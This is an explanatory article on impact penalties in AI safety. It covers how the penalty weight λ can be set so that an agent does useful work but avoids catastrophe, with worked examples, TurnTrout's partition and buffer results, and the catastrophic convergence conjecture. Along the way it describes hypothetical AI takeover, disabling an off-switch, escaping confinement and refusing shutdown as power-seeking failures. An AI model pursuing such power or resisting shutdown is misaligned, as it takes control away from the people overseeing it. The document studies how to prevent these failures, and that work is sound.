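# The catastrophe gap argument: is there a safe range of impact penalty strength?

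## Impact penalties and the problem of setting their weight

In AI safety, an impact penalty is a term in an agent's objective that lowers the agent's score according to how much it disturbs its surroundings. If the penalty is too light, a capable agent can still do great harm, and if it is too heavy, the agent does nothing. According to the catastrophe gap argument, workable settings exist between these extremes because catastrophes disturb the world far more than useful work does.

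Impact penalties are meant to address a difficulty with stating goals. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, filter the spam in an email account or cure one person's cancer. A weak AI will probably pursue these goals as its designers intend, by improving production, sorting incoming messages or searching for compounds that attack cancer cells. A very powerful AI could instead seize the Earth's resources to make paperclips, and then those of other planets. It could stop spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy every cancer cell in the patient by killing her. Each action satisfies the corresponding goal as written, and a naive version of the paperclip goal requires the takeover.

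The standard fix is to add exclusions to the goal, such as not killing or imprisoning anyone and not reducing anyone's happiness or liberty. A more powerful AI can do harm in more ways, so it needs a longer list. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a shorter instruction, to pursue the goal while leaving the rest of the world much as it would otherwise have been. An AI that followed it would make a few more paperclips or filter a few more messages, and the designer would not need to foresee the particular disaster that the instruction prevents.

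*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives a second reason. Designers usually correct a faulty objective after they have watched it go wrong. If a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment by then, the correction comes too late. If the agent avoids large changes in the meantime, the correction is still worth making.

### The objective and its two extremes

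Suppose that the agent chooses among plans, where a plan is a complete course of action. With an impact penalty, it picks the plan with the highest value of

u − λI

The first term, u, is the proxy utility, a score between 0 and 1 that the designer gives the plan for how well it does the task. It is a proxy because it may fail to capture what the designer wants, as a count of paperclips fails to. The impact, I, is a nonnegative number that measures how far the plan changes the world compared with a baseline, usually what happens if the agent does nothing. The penalty weight, λ, sets how much proxy utility the agent must gain to justify each unit of impact. A plan with a proxy utility of 0.8 and an impact of 2 is worth 0.6 to the agent when λ is 0.1, and 0 when λ is 0.4.

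Notation varies between authors. Armstrong and Levinstein write μ for λ. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, divides the impact by a number R, so that R = 1/λ and a larger R makes a bolder agent. (TurnTrout is the forum name of Alex Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*.)

When λ is very large, the agent does nothing. Suppose that inaction has no impact and a proxy utility of zero, and that the lowest-impact alternative has an impact of 0.01. Since the proxy utility u cannot exceed 1, that alternative scores at most 1 − 0.01λ, which is negative once λ exceeds 100. Every other plan has more impact, so it also scores below zero. TurnTrout proves more generally that, for any finite set of plans, when λ is large enough, the agent takes the best-scoring plan among those with the least impact.

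At the other end, as λ approaches zero, the agent becomes an ordinary maximiser of proxy utility and could again choose a plan that leads to the takeover or the dead patient. With a finite set of plans, this already happens at some small positive weight, because the penalty is too small to displace the plan with the highest proxy utility.

A useful weight therefore has to rule out some plans and allow others. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a vase and an omelette. An agent that walks through a vase to cross a room slightly faster and an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette both do something irreversible. The right weight makes the penalty exceed the small gain from the shortcut but not the large reward for the omelette. These cases differ mostly in how much reward is at stake, whereas the catastrophe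 gap argument relies on a difference in how much impact is at stake.

The problem of choosing the weight persists beyond toy examples. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which studies present-day software and game-playing agents, describes the same tension between unsafe actions and paralysis. It notes that Turner's method offers no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target.

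### What impact is measured against

The impact of an agent's plan is measured against a baseline, which the designer has to choose. Work on side effects often uses what would happen if the agent took no action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this baseline is a reference point for measuring change, not a judgement of how well the agent performs.

Armstrong and Levinstein measure impact against the world in which the AI never turns on. To give that world a probability above zero, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Impact is then the difference between the world we would predict if the signal arrives and the world we would predict if it fails.

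Some other baselines give the agent bad incentives. One is the state of the world at the moment of deployment, which Krakovna and colleagues test in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the world can never return to its starting state, so an agent penalised for such departures has a reason to take the food off the belt. Comparing with a world in which the agent had done nothing throughout removes this incentive but can create another. If the agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction, it can collect the reward and then put the vase back, which returns the world to the baseline and ends the penalty.

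Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that one step. This penalizes each effect once and never penalizes inaction. Comparing only the two resulting states would miss delayed effects, such as when the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. Both groups therefore project events forward from each state and compare the projections. These choices change the numbers that λ multiplies, so a weight that suits one baseline may be far too lenient or too strict for another.

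### What a measure can count

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. No single feature matters much, but the idea is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. In one version, impact is the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of feature values. This difference cannot exceed 1, because it is between two probabilities, although the same paper describes the penalty as having no upper limit. A ceiling on impact matters for the catastrophe gap argument because it limits how many times more impact a catastrophe can have than useful work.

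A second family of measures counts the states of the world that the agent can still reach. The simplest version checks only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible change therefore gets the maximum penalty, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred, so the measure cannot distinguish accidents from catastrophes. Krakovna and colleagues replace it with relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. Pushing a box into a corner then gets a larger penalty than pushing it along a wall, because it puts more states out of reach.

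Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, counts changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. The designer supplies these auxiliary goals as reward functions, and they need not include the correct goal. For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect on that goal if it took action a in state s and acted as well as possible for that goal afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the changes:

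PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The size of this sum depends on the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards, so Turner and colleagues divide it by a normaliser. One choice, available when the auxiliary rewards are positive, is the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

With r for the ordinary task reward, the agent receives at each step

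r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals. Their attainable values would be 10, 6 and 4 if the agent did nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 if it took a certain action. The changes are 0, 3 and 1, which add up to 4. Dividing by the normaliser, 20, gives a scaled penalty of 0.2, so with λ at 0.5 the action reduces the agent's reward by 0.1.

Both the rise from 4 to 5 and the fall from 6 to 3 add to the penalty. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain. In *Impact Regularization*, Turner and Multicore describe the broader hope that an agent penalized for gaining control over the future will not take that control away from people. If that hope is sound, AUP should assign high impact to the catastrophes that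 involve seizing power.

The AUP formula applies to single steps, while u − λI applies to whole plans. TurnTrout connects them by taking u to be a plan's total discounted task reward and I to be its total discounted penalty before multiplication by λ. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong.

### Why proxy utility needs a ceiling

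If u can grow without limit, a plan's utility can outweigh the penalty in the objective u − λI, however large λ is. In a comment on TurnTrout's post, Donald Hobson asked what would happen if the AI found a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000. He guessed that such a plan would involve taking over the universe, and he did not want it to run. λ would have to exceed 10^950 to give that plan a negative score. At that weight, an ordinary plan with a utility of 1 and an impact of 1 would also score far below zero, so no weight would permit the ordinary plan and exclude the takeover.

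TurnTrout replied that utility in his argument lies between 0 and 1. Even if a takeover has an impact of 10^50, its proxy utility is then at most 1, so any λ above 10^−50 makes it worth less than doing nothing. A modest plan with a proxy utility of 0.5 and an impact of 1 has a positive value at any λ below 0.5. Hobson's example is therefore a good objection to an impact penalty only when the score is unbounded.

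Armstrong and Levinstein had already asked for a bounded u, for the same reason, and added that a value close to the maximum should be fairly easy to reach. For instance, a paperclip score might rise to 1 at a thousand paperclips and stop there. An AI with a modest factory could score nearly 1, so an extreme plan would add little. If only an extreme plan could score above 0.2, the AI would have much more to gain from one, even with the cap.

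Hobson preferred a constraint, under which the agent would maximise utility among plans whose impact stays under a fixed limit. Any limit below 10^50 excludes his plan, however high its utility. TurnTrout granted that the condition for a safety margin is simpler with constraints, but said there were good theoretical and computational reasons to avoid them. Krakovna and colleagues object that constraints are too rigid for a general rule about side effects. For example, a rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid the omelette at any reward. Hobson's limit on the amount of impact is less rigid, but the designer would still have to choose the number.

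### The argument and its sources

In the catastrophe gap argument, a plan is useful if it does the task well enough for the designer and causes no catastrophe, and catastrophic if the designer would never accept it, however well it scores. When proxy utility is bounded, a catastrophic plan can beat a useful one by at most 1 in proxy utility, while its impact may be thousands of times greater. Some penalty weights should therefore be low enough to leave the useful plan worth doing and high enough that every catastrophic plan's added penalty outweighs any added proxy utility. These weights form the safe band, which should exist whenever the impact gap is large enough. The impact gap is the impact of the least impactful catastrophe divided by that of the useful plan.

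In a paper dated 2015 and released as a preprint in 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a designer who gradually lowers the penalty's weight might go from an inactive AI to a dangerous one in a single step, and that for some tasks no safe weight may exist. TurnTrout published a defence on 25 February 2020. He assumed a measure that already assigns much higher impact to catastrophes than to reasonable plans, and calculated how large the gap must be to guarantee a given margin between them.

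## How a large enough gap produces a safe band

Suppose an agent has three plans. Doing nothing has an impact of 0 and a proxy utility of 0. A useful plan has an impact of 1 and a proxy utility of 0.7. A catastrophic plan has an impact of 10 and a proxy utility of 1, the highest possible score, because a takeover can score higher than honest work on a proxy such as a count of paperclips. The impact gap is therefore 10. At penalty weight λ, the plans are worth 0, 0.7 − λ and 1 − 10λ to the agent.

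| λ | Doing nothing | Useful plan | Catastrophic plan | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 | −9 | Doing nothing |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | −4 | Useful plan |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Useful plan |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.5 | Useful plan |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.8 | Catastrophic plan |

### Switching points

To find the exact weights at which the choice changes, compare any two plans p and q, where q has both more utility and more impact. The agent prefers q when

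u(q) − λI(q) > u(p) − λI(p)

Moving the impacts to one side and the utilities to the other gives

λ < (u(q) − u(p)) / (I(q) − I(p))

The right-hand side, q's extra utility per extra unit of impact, is the switching point between the two plans. When λ is higher, the extra penalty outweighs the extra utility and the agent chooses p. TurnTrout proves the same rule with the fraction inverted, because his R is 1/λ.

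As the penalty weight falls, the agent in the example switches from doing nothing to the useful plan at 0.7/1 = 0.7, and from the useful plan to the catastrophe at 0.3/9, or about 0.033. Any weight between these two values leads the agent to choose the useful plan, and the top of this safe band is 21 times the bottom.

A third switching point, between doing nothing and causing the catastrophe, is at λ = 1/10 = 0.1. It doesn't affect the agent's behaviour while the useful plan is available, but it divides the safe band into two parts. If the useful plan becomes impossible, perhaps because a supplier closes, an agent with λ = 0.3 does nothing. With λ = 0.05, it causes the catastrophe, which is worth 0.5 to it, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Weights between 0.033 and 0.1 are therefore safe only as long as the agent has something useful to do.

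### Why a gap in impact is not enough

If the useful plan's utility drops from 0.7 to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the impact gap is still 10, but no value of λ makes the agent choose the useful plan. The useful plan beats doing nothing only when λ is below 0.05, and at those values the catastrophe is better still. The catastrophe beats doing nothing once λ is below 0.1, so as λ falls, the agent switches directly from doing nothing to the catastrophe.

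A graph makes the reason visible. Put impact on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis, and draw a straight line from doing nothing, at the origin, to the catastrophe. At an impact of 1 the line has a height of 0.1. A useful plan above the line is best at some weight, and a useful plan below it is best at none. In general, if the useful plan has impact r and utility b, and the catastrophe has impact C and utility 1, the line's height at r is r/C. With only these three plans, a safe band therefore exists exactly when b is greater than r/C, or equivalently when

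C/r > 1/b

A useful plan with a utility of 0.7 needs a gap of about 1.4, but one with a utility of 0.05 needs a gap of more than 20.

This is a known limitation of weighted sums of objectives. *ParetoChat* (2026) gives the standard terms. An option is nondominated if no other option improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. A nondominated option is supported if some choice of weights makes it the best, and unsupported otherwise. The useful plan with a utility of 0.05 is nondominated, because the only plan with more utility also has more impact, but it is unsupported. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) points out that when the curve of nondominated options bows toward worse outcomes, weighted sums can reach only its extremes. With an impact penalty, the extremes are doing nothing and the plan with the highest proxy utility.

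Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest that a cautious agent should perhaps avoid any action off the efficient frontier of value and impact, the set of nondominated options. Maximizing u − λI already rules out such actions at every positive λ, since a plan with less utility and no less impact than another always scores lower. This provides little safety here, because the catastrophe in the example is also on the frontier, as no other plan has a utility of 1.

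### A guarantee for many plans

A capable agent has far more than three plans, and its designer cannot list them. Four numbers are enough for a guarantee:

- C, the least impact of any catastrophic plan
- r, the greatest impact of any useful plan
- a, the lowest proxy utility that the designer would accept
- b, the proxy utility of the best useful plan

The guarantee has two halves. For the first, take any catastrophic plan. Its utility is at most 1 and its impact is at least C, so it is worth at most 1 − λC. If λ is greater than 1/C, that is negative, and the agent would rather do nothing. For the second half, take the useful plan with utility b. Its impact is at most r, so it is worth at least b − λr. If λ is less than (b − a)/r, that exceeds a. A plan with utility below a cannot be worth more than a, even with no impact at all, so it loses to the useful plan. When both conditions hold,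 the agent's best plan has acceptable utility and causes no catastrophe. The following range of weights is therefore safe:

1/C < λ < (b − a)/r

The range contains at least one weight only if its lower end is below its upper end, which means that

C/r > 1/(b − a)

The left-hand side is the impact gap. The right-hand side depends on how far the best useful plan's score exceeds the designer's minimum. If the best useful plan scores 0.7 and the designer would accept 0.4, the gap must exceed about 3.3. If the designer insists on 0.65, the gap must exceed 20. A more demanding designer therefore needs a larger gap, even with the same catastrophes and useful plans.

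The minimum matters because some plans fall just short of it. Suppose the designer of the three-plan agent requires a utility of at least 0.5, and the agent also has a weaker plan with an impact of 0.05 and a utility of 0.49. The useful plan must now beat this plan as well as inaction. It offers 0.21 more utility for 0.95 more impact, so the agent chooses it only when the penalty strength is below about 0.22, instead of 0.7. This lowers the top of the band by more than two thirds, although the useful plan and the catastrophe have not changed. The guarantee puts the top at 0.2 to allow for the worst case, a plan that falls just short of the minimum and has no impact.

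The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With the half-hearted plan in the list and a catastrophe of impact 4, the condition fails because 1/4 is greater than 0.2, but a safe band still exists from 0.1 to 0.22. When the condition fails, a designer just can't prove from these four numbers alone that there is a safe weight.

The condition is harder to meet when the impact measure has a maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure is the largest difference between two probabilities, so C cannot exceed 1. The condition therefore requires r to be smaller than b − a. If the minimum is 0.4 and the best useful score is 0.7, every useful plan would have to shift the relevant probabilities by less than 0.3.

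### TurnTrout's partition theorems

TurnTrout reaches his version of this guarantee by asking which plan is best at each possible weight. The answers divide the positive numbers into consecutive intervals, a division he calls an impact partition. Several of his theorems describe its shape.

Each plan is best on at most one interval of λ. A plan's value is its utility minus λ times its impact, which is a straight line in λ, and two different straight lines cross at most once. If a rival becomes better than a plan as the designer lowers λ, that plan cannot be best again at any lower λ. TurnTrout also shows that two plans with different utility or impact can tie for best at only one value of λ, so ties make no practical difference.

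As λ falls from one interval to the next, the agent switches to plans with more utility and more impact. If every catastrophe has more impact than every useful plan, the agent will choose all the useful plans it will ever choose before it chooses its first catastrophe. There is then a single safe band instead of several with dangerous stretches between them. A designer who has set λ below this band cannot reach another safe setting by lowering it further, because the agent will only switch to plans with even more impact than the catastrophe it has already chosen.

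Each further unit of utility requires more impact than the last. TurnTrout illustrates this with three jobs. Mowing a lawn pays 20 dollars for one hour, tending a garden pays 15 dollars for one hour, and a newspaper route pays 45 dollars for four hours. Dollars stand for utility, hours stand for impact, and λ is the value that a worker puts on an hour. Gardening is never the best choice, because mowing pays more for the same time. The newspaper route is better than mowing only for a worker who values an hour at less than about 8.33 dollars, because it offers 25 more dollars for three more hours. The route's average pay of 11.25 dollars an hour is not the threshold, because a worker who values an hour at that much comes out 8.75 dollars ahead by mowing and only breaks even by delivering papers.

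The catastrophe in the running example is like the newspaper route. Compared with doing nothing, it yields an average of 0.1 units of utility per unit of impact. But the useful plan already yields 0.7 units of utility for one unit of impact, so choosing the catastrophe instead adds only 0.3 for nine more units of impact, or about 0.033 per unit. A good useful plan thus makes the catastrophe less attractive, which is why the band in the example extends below 0.1.

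In principle, a designer could compute the whole partition. TurnTrout gives a procedure that discards the dominated plans, starts from the plan with the least impact and repeatedly finds the next plan to become optimal. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of plans, and he concedes that the set of plans is usually huge.

Bounds on when one particular plan will appear are no better. The latest point at which a plan can take over depends on how much it improves on the plan with the next-highest score. If a computer stores scores as ordinary 32-bit numbers, that improvement could be as small as 10^−7. A plan with an impact of 1 might then not take over until λ fell to 10^−7, and most catastrophes would have taken over well before that. TurnTrout avoids this problem by requiring only that some acceptable plan appear. The relevant difference in utility is then b − a, which can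 be a reasonable size even with millions of nearly identical plans in between.

### The size of the buffer

A safe band may exist and still be too narrow to use, so TurnTrout defines a margin. The buffer is the top of the safe band divided by the bottom, and he calls a partition α-buffered if a lower bound on this ratio is at least 1 + α. If α is 1, the top is at least twice the bottom. From the two ends of the guaranteed range, the criterion is

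(C/r)(b − a) ≥ 1 + α

In his example, catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of reasonable plans, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in utility. The product of 10 and 0.3 is 3, so α is 2. If the useful plans have an impact of at most 1, the guaranteed band runs from 0.1 to 0.3.

The lower end of that band comes from comparing catastrophes with doing nothing. TurnTrout refines it by comparing them with a useful plan. Compared with a plan of utility a, a catastrophe gains at most 1 − a in utility and has at least C − r more impact, so it cannot win when λ is above (1 − a)/(C − r). If the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, this is 0.6/9, or about 0.067. The band then runs from 0.067 to 0.3, and the ratio of its ends is 4.5. TurnTrout calls this "4.5-buffering", but he defines α as the ratio minus one, which is 3.5. One of his exercises follows the definition.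 When reasonable utilities run from 0.5 to 0.7, guaranteeing 2.6-buffering requires a gap of at least 10, which is where the ratio reaches 3.6.

The second half of the guarantee already relies on a useful plan with utility b. Comparing catastrophes with that plan lowers the edge again, to (1 − b)/(C − r). In the running example, this edge is 0.033, which is the exact switching point.

| Catastrophes compared with | Lower edge | Value in TurnTrout's case | Buffer | α |
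|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 1/C | 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| The worst useful plan | (1 − a)/(C − r) | 0.067 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| The best useful plan | (1 − b)/(C − r) | 0.033 | 9 | 8 |

With the last of these edges, the gap only has to exceed (1 − a)/(b − a), which is 2 here, compared with 3.3 for the simple test. The drawback of the wider bands is that, as with the three-plan agent, any weight below 0.1 might be unsafe if the useful plans stopped being available, while a weight above 0.1 would leave the agent idle.

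TurnTrout's refined test is easier to pass than the simple one only when the gap is greater than 1/a, where a is the minimum utility, though he states that it is always easier. With a gap of 10 and a minimum utility of 0.05, the refined edge is about 0.106, slightly worse than the simple test's 0.1. Once the impact penalty is subtracted, a plan worth that little is a poorer alternative to catastrophe than doing nothing. The exception is unimportant for any designer who sets a reasonable minimum.

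The buffer is a ratio because the units of impact are arbitrary. If a designer multiplied every impact by 1,000, both ends of the band would fall by a factor of 1,000 and the buffer would stay the same. A large buffer therefore doesn't show where the band lies, but it does show how much error the designer can make in estimating the impacts. With a simple buffer of 3, the guaranteed band stays open even if the true impact gap is almost three times smaller than the designer believed. TurnTrout thinks even α = 2 is probably more than anyone needs. That is a judgement about how accurately someone could estimate the gap, and the theorem neither supports nor refutes it.

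The buffer also allows a comparison between the penalty and Hobson's hard limit on impact. In the running example, the useful plan wins under any limit from 1 up to, but not including, 10, so the limit's buffer equals the impact gap of 10. TurnTrout prefers the penalty partly because it tends to put catastrophes further away, and here it does, with a buffer of 21. Once the half-hearted plan is added, however, the penalty's buffer shrinks to about 6.6, while the limit's stays at 10. The penalty's buffer is larger when the catastrophe offers little extra utility, but smaller when the useful plan offers little more utility than an easier one.

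### What the guarantee assumes

TurnTrout assumes a finite set of plans, but the partition can look quite different if an agent can vary its effort continuously. Suppose a plan with impact I has a utility of √I, for every I between 0 and 1. The best impact is then 1/(4λ²) for any penalty weight λ of at least 0.5. At λ = 1 the agent accepts an impact of 0.25, and at λ = 2 it accepts about 0.06. Most plans are best at a single weight instead of over an interval, and the agent never reaches inaction, however high λ is.

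Some of this structure survives when there are infinitely many plans. *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals* (2024) concerns objectives made of one function plus a weighted second function, which is the form of an impact penalty. At all but countably many weights, all the best options share the same trade-off. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, extend the result to weighted sums of several objectives, with no restriction on the set of options. For an impact penalty, this means that at almost every λ the best plans all have the same utility and the same impact, although the plans themselves may differ. Klemenc and Scagliotti also caution that some nondominated options may not be best at any weight, so a useful plan can still be unsupported when there are infinitely many plans.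 The two-part guarantee carries over unchanged, because it needs only that a best plan exists and that the agent picks it.

Real agents will sometimes pick a plan that is slightly worse than the best, because their search is imperfect or because they misjudge a plan's value. Let δ be the largest amount by which the chosen plan's true value can fall short of the best available. A catastrophe must then be worth less than −δ to be out of the question, and the useful plan must beat every inadequate plan by more than δ. The guaranteed band narrows to

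(1 + δ)/C < λ < (b − a − δ)/r

In TurnTrout's case, an error of 0.1 shrinks the band from 0.1–0.3 to 0.11–0.2. At about 0.18 it disappears.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a related result for agents meant to accept being switched off. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, including a version of the AUP penalty and the task utility, which lies between −B and B. Nayebi requires the penalty's weight, divided by the task's weight, to exceed 2B/|c_min|. Here 2B is the most task utility the agent could gain, and |c_min| acts as the smallest penalty that has to deter it, so the condition has the same form as λ > 1/C. The result has no counterpart to the upper end of the safe band, because Nayebi counts any nonzero penalty as a failure and lets the agent pursue its task only where the penalty is zero.

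Nayebi then allows for errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning. The probability that the agent fails in a single step is at most a constant times the sum of the planning error and four times the score error. The constant is the sum of the reciprocals of the margins by which the agent satisfies the weight conditions, so doubling every margin halves the bound.

The designer also needs the four numbers, though cautious estimates are enough. Suppose the true values are the ones in TurnTrout's case, but the designer puts C at 8 instead of 10 and r at 1.5 instead of 1. This gives a band from 0.125 to 0.2, which lies inside the true guaranteed band of 0.1 to 0.3. Estimates that err in the other direction can give a band that is partly or wholly unsafe. Naiff and Goel maintain that setting the weight remains an open problem even with a correct penalty function. TurnTrout's theorem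 reduces that problem to estimating a few quantities, and he accepts that the reasoning about the ratio of impacts will still be informal.

Finally, the measure has to be accurate for every catastrophe, because C is the lowest impact of any of them. Suppose that the three-plan agent finds a second catastrophic plan with a utility of 1, to which the measure mistakenly assigns an impact of 0.5. This plan has more utility than the useful plan and less measured impact, so the agent prefers it to the useful plan at every weight. There is then no safe band, however large the impact of the first catastrophe.

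## Whether catastrophes score far higher on impact than useful work

The guarantee takes two impacts as given, the smallest of any catastrophe (C) and the largest of any useful plan (r). With the utilities in TurnTrout's example, its simple form requires C to be more than about 3.3 times r. The agent responds only to the scores its impact measure assigns, and measures differ in how far apart they score a takeover of the world and a shipment of paperclips, even though few people would doubt that the takeover changes more.

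### Disturbing many features at once

Armstrong and Levinstein call their long list of unrelated features "twenty billion questions". Each feature works like a question about the world, and all the possible worlds that share a full set of answers form one cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of questions, so three hundred yes-or-no questions give about 10^90 cells, more than the number of particles in the observable universe. A modest plan affects few of the answers, but Armstrong and Levinstein expect that adding questions will fairly quickly make it harder for an AI to seize power without affecting the answers.

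They concede that an AI in control of the world could set the features to any values, including the original ones. The measure therefore has to detect the steps towards a takeover, because it might show no change once the takeover is complete.

The takeover's impact score also depends on how the measure combines the features. Armstrong and Levinstein's version takes the largest change in the probability of any one cell. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no features are uncertain, which gives about a million equally likely cells. A useful plan that settles one feature doubles the probability of half the cells and reduces the rest to zero, so its impact is about one in a million. A takeover that settles all twenty puts all the probability into one cell, so its impact is almost 1, about a million times that of the useful plan.

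Now suppose the takeover leaves those twenty features uncertain and reverses a thousand others that were certain, such as whether particular cities have lights at night. The probability of each old cell falls from one in a million to zero, and the probability of each new cell rises from zero to one in a million. The takeover's impact now equals the useful plan's, and the gap is 1. This version of the measure depends on how far the AI narrows the range of outcomes and can fail to reflect how many things the AI changes.

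If impact were the sum of the changes in probability across all features, the takeover would score 1,000 and the useful plan 0.5. A takeover changes many features, which is a good reason to expect a gap under a sum but a weaker reason under a maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein allow that "softer" versions of their maximum could also work, but they don't settle on one. Naiff and Goel define impact as the expected size of the largest change in any single feature, which has the same weakness because a thousand complete reversals count no more than a single one.

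Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures is based on how easily an observer could tell afterwards that the AI had been switched on. They compare a low-impact AI to an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London who left no record. An AI that reshapes the world leaves traces almost everywhere, so a small random sample of later facts would reveal it. Their formula gives the fraction of the facts an observer would have to sample for the evidence to exceed ten to one on average. As printed, it gives a larger penalty to an AI that leaves fewer traces, so a designer would have to use something like its reciprocal. If sampling a millionth of the facts were enough to reveal a takeover, and revealing a useful plan took a ten-thousandth, the takeover would score 100 times higher using the reciprocal.

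### Changing what the agent could do

AUP relies on links between an agent's abilities. In Turner and colleagues' examples, a hiker can no longer reach the airport as quickly, paint on a factory floor interferes with every goal that involves keeping the floor clean, and damage to expensive equipment makes many kinds of widget harder to produce. If abilities are linked this widely, an action that transforms the world should change the agent's ability to pursue almost any goal, including goals the designer never listed. The clearest example is avoiding shutdown, which led them to count gains in ability as well as losses.

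Ordinary work should change an agent's power much less than a catastrophe would. TurnTrout wants a measure that is easy to specify and scores catastrophes far higher than reasonable plans. He thinks that a penalty on gaining power does this in principle, because most realistic tasks have good solutions that require no undue power. For example, an agent that makes paperclips could make its production line more efficient without building more factories or copying itself. He adds that nobody has fully turned this idea into a working formula.

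### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

A penalty on power separates catastrophes from useful work only if catastrophes involve gaining power. TurnTrout (2020) proposes in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* that they usually do: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." The post is part of the sequence *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), which also includes his argument about penalty weights.

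An optimal policy is the course of action that best achieves a given goal. Roughly, a goal is unaligned if a far-sighted agent could pursue it optimally and still not do what we want. A catastrophe, in TurnTrout's sense, destroys someone's ability to get what they want. He calls a catastrophe objective if it does this to many agents at once, as an asteroid strike would.

TurnTrout argues for the conjecture in two steps. The first is that people's long-term prospects remain reasonably good as long as they keep control of the future. People value many things, and much of that value adds up over places and times, so a loss in one place still leaves something to gain elsewhere. He contrasts this with an agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe, for which a single knot would be a catastrophe. Human values do not seem to be so fragile.

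He then argues that an agent realistically has a reason to take control away from people only if this gives it more power to pursue its own goal. He imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, with identical reward functions, under which each is rewarded for its own power. They still come into conflict, because each could achieve more with the resources the other is using. A paperclip maker and a staple maker would compete for the same reason, without any hostility. If both steps are right, the best plan for an agent with no incentive to gain power should not be catastrophic.

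TurnTrout supports the conjecture with theorems and thought experiments. The theorems suggest that most optimal agents that care about the future try to gain control over their environment. In the thought experiments, an AI becomes more capable of achieving its goal when it escapes confinement, refuses to shut down or covers the world with paperclips. TurnTrout acknowledges that the theorems apply only to optimal policies in fully observable environments, conditions that real agents do not meet. The post reports no experiment. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), tests AUP in toy gridworlds and in environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die by fixed rules. These tests can show that an agent keeps its options open, but not how much power a real catastrophe would take.

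At the end of the sequence, TurnTrout gives the conjecture a 70% chance of being true. If it is true, he gives an 85% chance that a penalty on power in the intuitive sense prevents catastrophe, so the chance of both is about 60%. He gives only a 25% chance that a simple closed-form solution to catastrophe avoidance exists. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that very few objective functions would select a non-catastrophic outcome. That supports the claim that unaligned goals are dangerous, but not the claim that the danger always comes through power.

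TurnTrout later added a warning to the post because it treats reward functions as specifying goals. He came to regard this as a misconception, since rewards in training adjust a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming what it pursues. The catastrophe gap argument assumes an agent that maximises u − λI, so the conjecture is still relevant to that argument. The conjecture is less informative about a system that was only trained on that score.

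Even if the conjecture is true, it does not imply a particular size for the gap. TurnTrout writes that lowering the penalty avoids catastrophe if catastrophes require, for example, ten times as much power as reasonable policies, but the factor of ten is only an illustration. A catastrophe that needed only twice as much power would also fit the conjecture.

The conjecture also allows exceptions, as the word "tend" indicates. TurnTrout mentions a goal that values harm for its own sake, and an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war. A single exception with low enough impact could break the guarantee. The best answer is that an exception threatens the safe band only if the agent has a reason to choose it. Suppose the plan that leads to the grid failure has a proxy utility of 0.2 and an impact of 1.5. The useful plan, with a utility of 0.7 and an impact of 1, beats it at every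 penalty weight. A catastrophe that also scores well on the proxy is more dangerous, and the conjecture is about why such catastrophes score well. The conjecture doesn't protect against a war the agent doesn't foresee, because neither the plan's utility nor its penalty will reflect the war.

### Measures that ignore what people value

A purely physical measure can rank harmless changes above terrible ones. Naiff and Goel describe an "orbit imbalance problem", in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that the planets' orbits will deviate significantly within a billion years. If impact is measured as the amount of mass displaced, killing every human being is trivial by comparison. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, and all living people together about 5 × 10^11 kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth as much.

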